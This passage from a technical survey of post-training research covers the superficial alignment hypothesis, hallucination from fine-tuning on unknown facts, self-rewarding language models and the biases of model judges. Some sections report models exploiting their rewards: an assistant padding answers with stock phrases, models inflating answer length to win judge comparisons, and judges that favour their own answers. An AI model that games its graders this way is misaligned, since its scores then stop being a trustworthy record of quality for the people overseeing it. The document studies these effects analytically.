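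Hewitt and colleagues looked for the simplest change that would make a base model follow instructions. They first trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted, so that nothing in the data linked a response to a request. The resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons with a model trained on the complete instruction-response pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4%.

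A further test confirmed that the model had already learned the link between request and response before instruction tuning. The untuned model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning. So a base model can give a fitting response a higher probability than a mismatched one, but it may give text that isn't a response at all a higher probability than either, which would explain GPT-3's rambling.

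Training on responses to only one kind of task can still teach a model to answer other requests. Models trained only on mathematics problems or only on poems gave ordinary answers to ordinary requests, and won about 23% of comparisons. Training on chess games did not help, because the model then answered almost everything with chess moves.

Hewitt and colleagues did no training and instead adjusted the base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules slowly raise the probability of ending the response, penalize repeated tokens, and shift the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, but only 10.4% without the rule about ending. The rules contain no knowledge of any subject, so whatever the model got right came from pretraining. An evenly matched model would have won 50%, however, so tuning does more than teach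 a model to stop.

One objection is that developers may have mixed instruction data into the pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues repeated most of the tests on an OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally done so, and got similar results.

### Tasks on which more examples keep helping

Most of this evidence concerns chat, but Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, studied tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. They tuned several base models on up to 10,000 examples and found that performance $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, with a constant $b$ for each model and task. This means that every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. Each further gain takes more examples, but the gains do not stop after the first thousand.

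Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one trained on LIMA's data and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version in 0.24%. Style can affect this kind of comparison enough to hide a threefold difference in accuracy, so LIMA's success with human and machine judges is poor evidence about reasoning.

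Similarly, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The model may have been learning to reason better, or becoming more reliable at reasoning it could already do. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

They have a stronger case on new facts. They collected 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended and wrote two questions about each. For example, a direct question asked which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder one asked who that artist's father was. A version of the model already tuned for multi-step reasoning answered 27% of the harder questions. After training on the events and the direct questions, it answered 55%, though it had never seen the harder questions. The same training raised the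 plain base model's score from 12% to only 37%. Tuning can therefore add knowledge that a model can use, but people supplied that knowledge, and Self-Instruct has no comparable source of facts.

Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong in the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, arguing that post-training (everything after pretraining) now goes far beyond style and pointing to the long chains of reasoning that recent models write. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than studies of chat had implied. Lambert still sees post-training mainly as elicitation, which is consistent because drawing out an ability could take a great deal of training and change much more than the format of the answers.

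The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that a little training on format is enough to bring it out. The objections weaken the second claim more than the first.

### Measuring how much a model still needs

Part of the disagreement comes from words such as "knowledge" and "format", which nobody had defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model:

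$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

Here $\text{len}(P)$ is the length of the program $P$ in bits, and $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to deal with ordinary language as well as arithmetic. With a model, it might need only a good prompt. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but can be done by a short one with it.

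No procedure can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured them. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis each gave them a way to do it:

- **Few examples.** The program contains some training examples in compressed form. It unpacks them, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Few parameters.** The program contains the weights of a small LoRA adapter, at 16 bits each or fewer.
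- **Prompting.** The program contains a compressed prompt, which it places before each question.

The model itself does the compression. Text to which it assigns high probability takes few bits to store, so an example that the model would be likely to write adds little to the program's length. The length also includes the Python script that runs everything, but not standard software libraries. For each program length, the team kept the best score from any method. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

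The table gives some of the results for models that had only been pretrained. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

| Model | Test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (about 0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
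| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (about 0.5 kilobytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% would fit in a paragraph, and most of it is overhead. The script alone takes 3,704 bits for a prompting program and 2,832 for one that trains on examples, which leaves about 650 to 1,500 bits for anything specific to mathematics. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems.

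The objections have a point when it comes to the best scores. SmolLM3 reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space its three billion weights take up. Olmo3-7B needed programs megabytes in size for its best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis never required a few examples to bring a model to its maximum. A short program can be enough for a good score, but the last few points can take a very long one, so the definition includes a target score.

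*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives a similar answer. It counts as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its output layer, and by that standard mathematics needs more than superficial knowledge. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this kind of retraining, it produced long programs and low scores, so it is a poor way to find out how little a model needs.

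They also measured post-trained models. For these, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain, and SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training had made strong performance much easier to reach, but the developers had included the training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, so part of this effect may come from practice on the same kinds of question.

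All these lengths are upper bounds, so a short program proves that a model needs little help with a task, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. This is probably true of SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes. The whole mathematics training set compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program that stored it and repeated the training should, in principle, get a similar score with less than a thousandth of the length. Nobody can yet measure how long the program would have to be without a model, so the amount of information the model contributes is unknown. There is also no agreed length at which adaptation stops being superficial.

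A more basic limit for self-training is that the measure counts information but not the effort of finding the program or the time it takes to run. A short script could have a model write millions of problems, check its answers by running code and train on the correct ones. The task would still count as simple even if the model gained a skill that no practical amount of sampling could have shown beforehand. Low task complexity is good evidence of elicitation only when the program also runs quickly, as with a prompt or a few examples.

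### Facts the model did not know

Training a model on facts it does not know has a drawback. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied whether it makes the model hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods as facts. They used a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google base model, and simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. Before training, they gave the model each question with ten different few-shot prompts and collected 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was true of 36% of the facts.

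They then trained the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when performance was at its best, most of the unknown facts had not yet stuck and had done almost no harm. With more training they did stick, and answers to other questions got worse. A simple formula describes the accuracy on those questions, in percent, quite well:

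$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact does about as much harm as learning a known one does good. In the extreme case, the model trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes, and its accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly before tuning was 55.8%. When the same training stopped early, its accuracy on those questions was 95.6%.

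*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two later findings that may explain the damage. When a tuned model meets a question it cannot answer, it imitates the answers it was trained to give about facts it did not know. It also assigns a higher probability to newly learned names in irrelevant contexts. Training in reasoning seems to offer some protection. In the experiment with news events, the version tuned for reasoning made up fewer details than the base model, but still some.

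This gives self-written data an advantage over distillation. A model that writes its own answers will rarely include a true fact that it could not produce in 170 attempts, but a stronger teacher may include many. Alpaca makes things up more often than its teacher, which fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that unknown facts were the cause.

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the most useful facts to train on were those the model got right with some few-shot prompts but not others. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for training on facts it always got right. A model's own samples contain many facts of this kind, but also wrong answers about them.

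### How self-made data can amplify false statements

Suppose a model names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania in half of its samples and the correct answer, Dodoma, in 40%. If it trains only on its most frequent answer to each question, it will become nearly certain that the capital is Dar es Salaam. Training on a single sampled answer to each question is not much safer if the model memorizes that answer. Over many questions, the share of correct answers would stay about the same, but the model would give its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones. Its samples would disagree much less often, so errors would be harder to find by sampling again and comparing answers. When the model writes data for the next round, it may use the false statement as a premise for others.

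Self-Instruct's filters offer little protection against factual errors because they do not check facts. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, call the amplification of such errors a critical challenge for repeated self-training. In their method, the model writes out the facts that an answer depends on and checks them, and the results determine which examples it trains on. Over several rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 52.79% to 56.54%. Such selection can evidently keep repeated self-training from making a model worse, at least for a few rounds. But the model still checks the facts against its own memory, so an error it makes consistently is likely to pass.

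## How a model rewards its own answers

A model that trains repeatedly on its own answers needs a way to pick out the good ones. In self-rewarding, the model grades the answers itself. Yuan and colleagues introduced this method in January 2024, after two earlier methods that used a separate grader.

### Earlier methods with a separate grader

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human judgments of harm with a model's. The researchers gave a language model two responses to a provocative prompt, along with one of 16 written principles, and asked which response was less harmful. They then trained a separate reward model on 182,831 of these judgments and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, and used reinforcement learning to tune an assistant to score well with it. The reward model stayed fixed during this stage, so it couldn't adapt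 when the assistant, after too much training, began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with DPO on 10,000 human preference pairs, then had it write four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions. An existing reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst of each four became a new preference pair. A second round of DPO on the old and new pairs raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 50.2% to 53.6%.

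Yuan and colleagues kept the repeated rounds but removed the reward model. Their language model grades answers when prompted, so grading is one more instruction to follow. A model that gets better at following instructions might therefore also get better at grading.

### Seed data and the training loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta. Their seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They took 3,200 instructions from it, each with a top-ranked answer, and trained one copy of the base model on these alone as a baseline.

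The researchers also wanted examples of judging. Open Assistant has people's rankings of answers but no grades or explanations, so the baseline model wrote a short justification and a grade out of five for each answer. The researchers kept these only when the grades matched people's ranking of the answers. They also dropped some examples with a grade of 4, which the model gave very often. This left 1,630 judging examples.

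Training the base model on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round has five steps:

1. **Prompts.** Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat version of the same base model, writes new prompts by the Self-Instruct method.
2. **Answers.** The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. **Grades.** The same model grades each answer three times, and the program averages the grades, because they vary from sample to sample.
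4. **Pairs.** The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If all four averages are equal, the program discards the prompt.
5. **Training.** DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ trains the current model on the pairs.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts, and these pairs trained M2. The second produced 6,942 pairs from about 15,000 other prompts, and these trained M3. The share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from roughly 79% to 46%. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the drop, but more ties among M2's grades would cause one.

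The grading prompt awards up to five points, one at a time:

- The answer is relevant and gives some information.
- It covers a substantial part of the question.
- It answers the basic parts of the question in a useful way.
- It is clearly from an AI assistant's perspective, comprehensive and well organized.
- It is expert, engaging and tailored to the user, with nothing extraneous.

None of these criteria directly measures whether the answer is true. In one of the judging examples, a contributor answers the question "Who are you?" by saying they are an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The reply answers the question and is presumably honest, but it gets 1 out of 5, partly because it isn't written from an AI assistant's perspective.

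### One prompt from grades to loss

One of the generated prompts asked for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Suppose M1 writes four answers and grades them as follows (the grades are invented):

| Answer | Three grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |

A and D form the preference pair, and the program discards B and C. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of M1. Before the first update the two are identical, so both probability ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that training then makes A three times as probable as it was and D a third as probable. The loss becomes

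$$-\log \sigma\left(0.1 \ln 3 - 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx -\log \sigma(0.22) \approx 0.59$$

The grades affect this calculation only by determining which answer is the better one, so a small difference in grades counts as much as a large one. The loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. It would still be 0.59 if A became half as probable and D one eighteenth as probable, so DPO can make even the better answer less probable.

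The real pair for this prompt, printed in the published version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, shows how small the difference between winner and loser can be. Both answers give the same eight tips, in almost the same order and often in the same words. The winner names three photo-editing apps and ends with general advice, while the loser suggests using a lamp indoors. M1 could evidently produce all eight tips already, so training on this pair could change little except presentation.

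### How much the models improved

The table shows the main results. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. Judging agreement is how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and Natural Questions contains factual questions from web searches.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
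| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judging agreement with people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MMLU | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |
| Natural Questions | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| GSM8K | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, M3's win rate of 20.44% was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%), a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%) and Llama 2-Chat (13.87%). A fourth round raised it to 22.97%, a gain about half the size of the previous one. Yuan and colleagues expect further rounds to stop helping.

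GPT-4 also compared the models on 256 other prompts. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of cases and lost in 11.7%. M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. M1 did about as well as the baseline that had no judging examples, so learning to judge didn't by itself improve the answers.

In the human evaluation, team members compared each model's answers with the baseline's on 50 instructions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each later model had a larger advantage over the baseline. This agrees with GPT-4's judgments, but the test was small, and people may also favor longer answers.

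Most of the improvement in judging came from the judging examples, which depend on human rankings. They raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% of pairs to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then raised it to 81.7%. The later gain is still interesting because the self-training data contained hardly anything that looked like judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it followed instructions better in general. Among answers to which the model gave full marks, the share that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3% in M2 and then fell to 43.2%.

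The wording of the grading prompt mattered far more. Yuan and colleagues first tried the five-level scale from instruction backtranslation, which describes each grade in a paragraph and has the judge choose one. The baseline model agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs with that scale, compared with 65.1% with the additive version. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so much of the judging ability was already in the model but needed a suitable prompt.

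The judging examples were also important for producing enough pairs. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model sometimes didn't grade in the right format, and most of the grades it did give were 4s. Two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models improved much less.

### Why the losing answers matter

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding only the best answers to the instruction-tuning data. They used 11,254 answers with a perfect grade and weighted them against the seed data in several ways. In the example they report, the new model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

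Self-Instruct also trained only on examples to imitate, but its teacher saw examples in its prompt that its student did not. Here there is no such difference, so any improvement has to come from the filter. That filter may not be very selective, since it gave full marks to more than 11,000 answers. Instruction backtranslation also worked with only good examples, but people had written its answers.

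Another cause may be that good and bad answers share most of their text. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, reports direct evidence of this. Training Llama 2-Chat on its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems also made its wrong solutions more probable, almost as probable as the correct ones. This training gave 65.2% accuracy on GSM8K. Training on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, with an extra term in the loss to keep the correct ones probable, gave 73.1%.

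Preference pairs help only as long as the two answers differ. The direction in which DPO changes the weights for one pair is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,(1 - \sigma(m))\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $m = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)$ measures how far training has already separated the two answers. If the answers are nearly the same, the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing.

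Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran self-rewarding for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the pairs. The gap between winners and losers shrank to a ninth of its original size, because the model's worst answers improved along with its best. To widen the gap, they took losing answers from the original model when those had lower grades, and winning answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead when those had higher grades. With about the same amount of computing, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 19.69% to 29.44%. So ordinary self-rewarding levels off partly because its pairs become less informative, and the model may still have room to improve when that happens.

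### What the models got better at

Yuan and colleagues sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by subject and found gains in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. They infer that the method mainly lets models "better utilize their existing knowledge".

Results were similar on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Between M1 and M3, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the average for the other subjects, such as writing and role-play, rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Mathematics, coding and reasoning gained less even though they had far more room to improve. In reasoning alone, M3 scored 4.80, below the 5.30 of the baseline that had never trained on its own answers.

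The exam-style benchmarks also show no sign of new knowledge. Yuan and colleagues ran nine of them, and from M1 to M3 scores fell on seven. Scores rose by less than a point on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and stayed level on MMLU, where one would expect gains in factual knowledge to appear.

However, the falling scores don't prove that the models lost knowledge. For ARC and several other tests, the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and the training optimized something quite different. Natural Questions requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a model that has become wordier may lose points without losing knowledge. Format can change this score a lot. Training on the 3,200 seed examples alone raised the base model's score from 25.30% to 34.35%.

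Longer answers also make the gains harder to interpret. M3's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rates but don't estimate by how much. Answers grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, but the win rate rose slightly less in the second, so it doesn't simply track length. A longer answer can also be better if it includes more of what the model knows about the subject. That would benefit the user, though the training would still be eliciting knowledge the model already had.

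The way the loop builds its pairs supports the same reading. Every winning answer in the first round was the best of four samples from M1, so M1 could already write answers that good. If training only taught M2 to match the best of four samples from M1 every time, and M3 to do the same with samples from M2, then M3 would typically write the best of 16 samples from M1. DPO can go further, because it extends the difference between winner and loser instead of copying the winner. A direct test would compare M3's answers with those that M1 grades highest among 16 or more of its own. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a test, so their inference about existing knowledge is plausible but has only indirect support.

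### Why mathematics gained so little

Another explanation Yuan and colleagues give for the weak results in mathematics is that the Open Assistant prompts contained little reasoning. The model generated new data resembling those prompts, so it got little practice at reasoning. If this explanation is right, the method could still teach reasoning from different seed prompts.

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the ordinary self-rewarding method on mathematics problems, as a baseline, using two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 88.2% to 88.3% on GSM8K and from 69.0% to 70.2% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The 72-billion-parameter model lost a fraction of a point on both. Training on mathematical prompts was evidently not enough to produce a large improvement,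 although each round used at most 1,200 questions and the GSM8K scores were already high.

Zhang and colleagues blame the grades. It is hard to give a long solution a meaningful mark out of five, and one wrong step can spoil an otherwise good argument. In their own version, the model compares candidates for the next step in pairs and trains on the best and worst step. This took the smaller model from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH. (The model had learned to judge steps from examples that OpenAI's o1 wrote, so some of the credit belongs to a stronger model.)

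Pang and colleagues replaced the grades with a check against known answers. Their model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and a solution could win only if its final answer was correct. Over four rounds, accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. The comparison with self-rewarding isn't controlled, because Pang and colleagues also changed the prompts, added a human-written solution to the possible winners and used the extra term in the loss. That term was important, since plain DPO reached only 61.8% when trained on the same first-round pairs. Some of the improvement came from greater reliability. Before this training, the model already got 70.7% right when it solved each problem 32 times and gave its most common answer.

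A poor reward can hold back other tasks too. *CREAM* (2024) reports that self-rewarding worked best overall when an outside reward model ranked the answers. With Llama 3, though, the model's own rankings gave better results on all but one test when training adjusted for how consistent they were. So a model's own judgments can be good enough if the training allows for their unreliability.

The shortage of reasoning prompts probably explains part of the weak result in mathematics, but better prompts don't help much when the judge can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Rewarding organization and tone can improve advice on photography, because most of the candidate answers are already sound, but a clear and well-organized solution in mathematics can still be wrong.

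### How much help came from outside

The model writes and grades the answers in the preference pairs itself, so the later rounds are not distillation in the way Alpaca is. The process still used human work and other models in several places.

People wrote the 3,200 seed answers and the rankings behind the 1,630 judging examples. That is far less human data than the million or more annotations used to train Llama 2-Chat, which M3 outperformed on AlpacaEval. Researchers also wrote the rubric, which mattered a lot, since the other scale gave poor results. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a loop that needs no rubric, but that loop's reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response.

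Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, a skill it owes partly to Meta's human annotations. Llama 2-Chat may not have been essential, though. When Yuan and colleagues asked M1, M2 and M3 to write prompts in 30 trials, all three succeeded every time, but M2 and M3 tended to answer the prompts as well. The researchers used a fixed model mainly for convenience and did not report a full run without it.

The researchers used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to help decide when to stop training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each copy's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. These comparisons added very little information to the model, since choosing one copy out of 16, for instance, conveys at most four bits. But they made it possible to end a round before training on its own grades made the model worse. Without an outside judge, training might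 have gone on too long.

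## How later methods train the judge

Ordinary self-rewarding trains a model to write better answers, and any improvement in its grading is a side effect. But grading gets harder as the answers get better and more alike, so several later methods train or correct the judge directly.

### Why the judge becomes the bottleneck

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to the original method, reports that the five-point scale often gave the same score to answers that differed slightly in quality. Scores also approached the maximum as training went on, which made further improvement hard to detect.

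A small model may grade badly from the start. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tuned the base model Mistral 7B on instructions and judging examples, then ran ordinary self-rewarding on it. They tested its grades on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. Excluding ties, the grades identified the winner about 50% of the time, no better than chance. As one would expect, three rounds of training on such grades brought almost no improvement.

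The same researchers also started from Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model, and their results show how a preference for longer answers can look like improvement. Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%.

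### Telling bias from a deserved preference

A judge may also favor text because it wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 chat model judge summaries of news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. If two models agreed on whose summary was better, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries would add up to 1. The sum was higher for each pair of models, so at least one was favoring its own summaries.

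GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own work, the versions that recognized it better also preferred it more strongly. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they say the correlation doesn't prove it. False labels gave mixed evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one dataset, but the labels made no clear difference on the other.

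A model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own. To separate merit from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. They looked at cases where only one of two answers was correct. When the strongest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, they were right at least 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because a strong model that always chose its own answer would also be right most of the time against weaker rivals.

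When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a rival's right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the problem.

Even this may not be favoritism, since a judge that can't solve a problem may prefer a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They counted as bias only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer. On AlpacaEval prompts, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was better, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. The excess vanished for the smallest Qwen models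 but reached 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. About half of the earlier findings that the team rechecked were no longer statistically significant.

In self-rewarding, the same model writes all the candidate answers, so a general preference for its own text would cancel out if it raised every score equally. The greater risks are a preference for features that only some answers have, such as extra length, and mistakes that the model makes both when it answers and when it grades.

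### Four remedies and their gains

The table compares four remedies with ordinary self-rewarding. Each cell gives the score before and after the rounds of self-training. SCIR stands for self-consistent internal rewards, the method of Zhou and colleagues.

| Remedy | Starting model | Test | Ordinary self-rewarding | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.5 → 35.5 | 25.5 → 39.4 |
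| SCIR | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.7 → 10.7 | 10.8 → 24.9 |
| CREAM | Llama 3 | Average of five question sets | 80.2 → 80.7 | 80.2 → 83.4 |
| CREAM | Llama 2 | Average of five question sets | 49.4 → 40.1 | 49.4 → 50.5 |
| Process-based | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Average of six mathematics tests | 51.9 → 53.1 | 51.3 → 55.7 |
| Process-based | Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Average of six mathematics tests | 57.1 → 55.8 | 55.9 → 60.6 |

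The gains are not comparable between remedies, because the models and tests differ. In the Meta-Rewarding row, the ordinary method also includes length control.

### Grading the grades

In Meta-Rewarding, the model also judges its own judgments. It writes seven answers to each prompt and assesses each answer 11 times, giving a short explanation and a grade each time. The program picks the answer whose grades vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing the assessments of that answer two at a time and deciding which one applies the rubric more accurately. A rating system like the one used in chess turns these results into a ranking. The best and worst assessments become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

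Length control changes how the program chooses the answers for a pair. Suppose the grades run from 3.8 to 4.8, and the program treats grades in the top 40% of that range as tied with each other, and does the same for the bottom 40%. The shortest answer with a grade of at least 4.4 wins, and the longest with a grade of at most 4.2 loses. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters over four rounds.

As the table shows, most of the improvement came from self-rewarding with length control, and the meta-judge added about four points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the meta-judge added less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

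The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% to 66.6% after two rounds, then fell to 63.0%. The meta-judge also became more biased toward high grades. When two assessments gave different grades, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 on the same set of answers, so the remedy made the bunching of grades worse. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

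Meta-Rewarding needs no new human labels during its training rounds, but it starts with a chat model that Meta had already tuned. It also uses prompts written by Llama 2-Chat and the original method's judging examples, which rely on human rankings.

### Checking one reward against another

A model trained with DPO can score an answer by writing a grade or by computing its DPO reward, $\beta \log \rho(y)$, which rises as training makes the answer more probable. Zhou and colleagues found that in ordinary self-rewarding, the two scores disagreed on which answer was better in about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

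SCIR trains the model so that its two scores agree. It gets a judgment without generating text by using the probability the model gives each verdict when comparing two answers, averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. When one score favors an answer with a probability above 0.7, an extra loss term pulls the other score toward that probability. DPO uses a pair only if both scores rank the same answer higher.

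Agreement between the two scores is a useful filter, since they were more accurate on RewardBench pairs where they agreed than either was alone. Training on pairs where the scores agreed also beat training with Skywork-Reward-8B, an outside reward model, which reached a length-controlled win rate of only 15.9%. But both scores come from the same weights and can share an error, and training them to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. SCIR improved the model's answers to everyday requests, but results on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed, so there was no sign of new knowledge.

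The training rounds use no outside judge, but the team first trained the base model on LIMA's data, 5,000 Alpaca examples, and 2,000 judging examples. Part of its starting ability therefore came from people and from text-davinci-003.

*CREAM* compares the model with its own previous version. Both versions rank five answers to each prompt by the DPO reward, and $C$ is the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. If they agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, that prompt contributes 0.8. The training loss is

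$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

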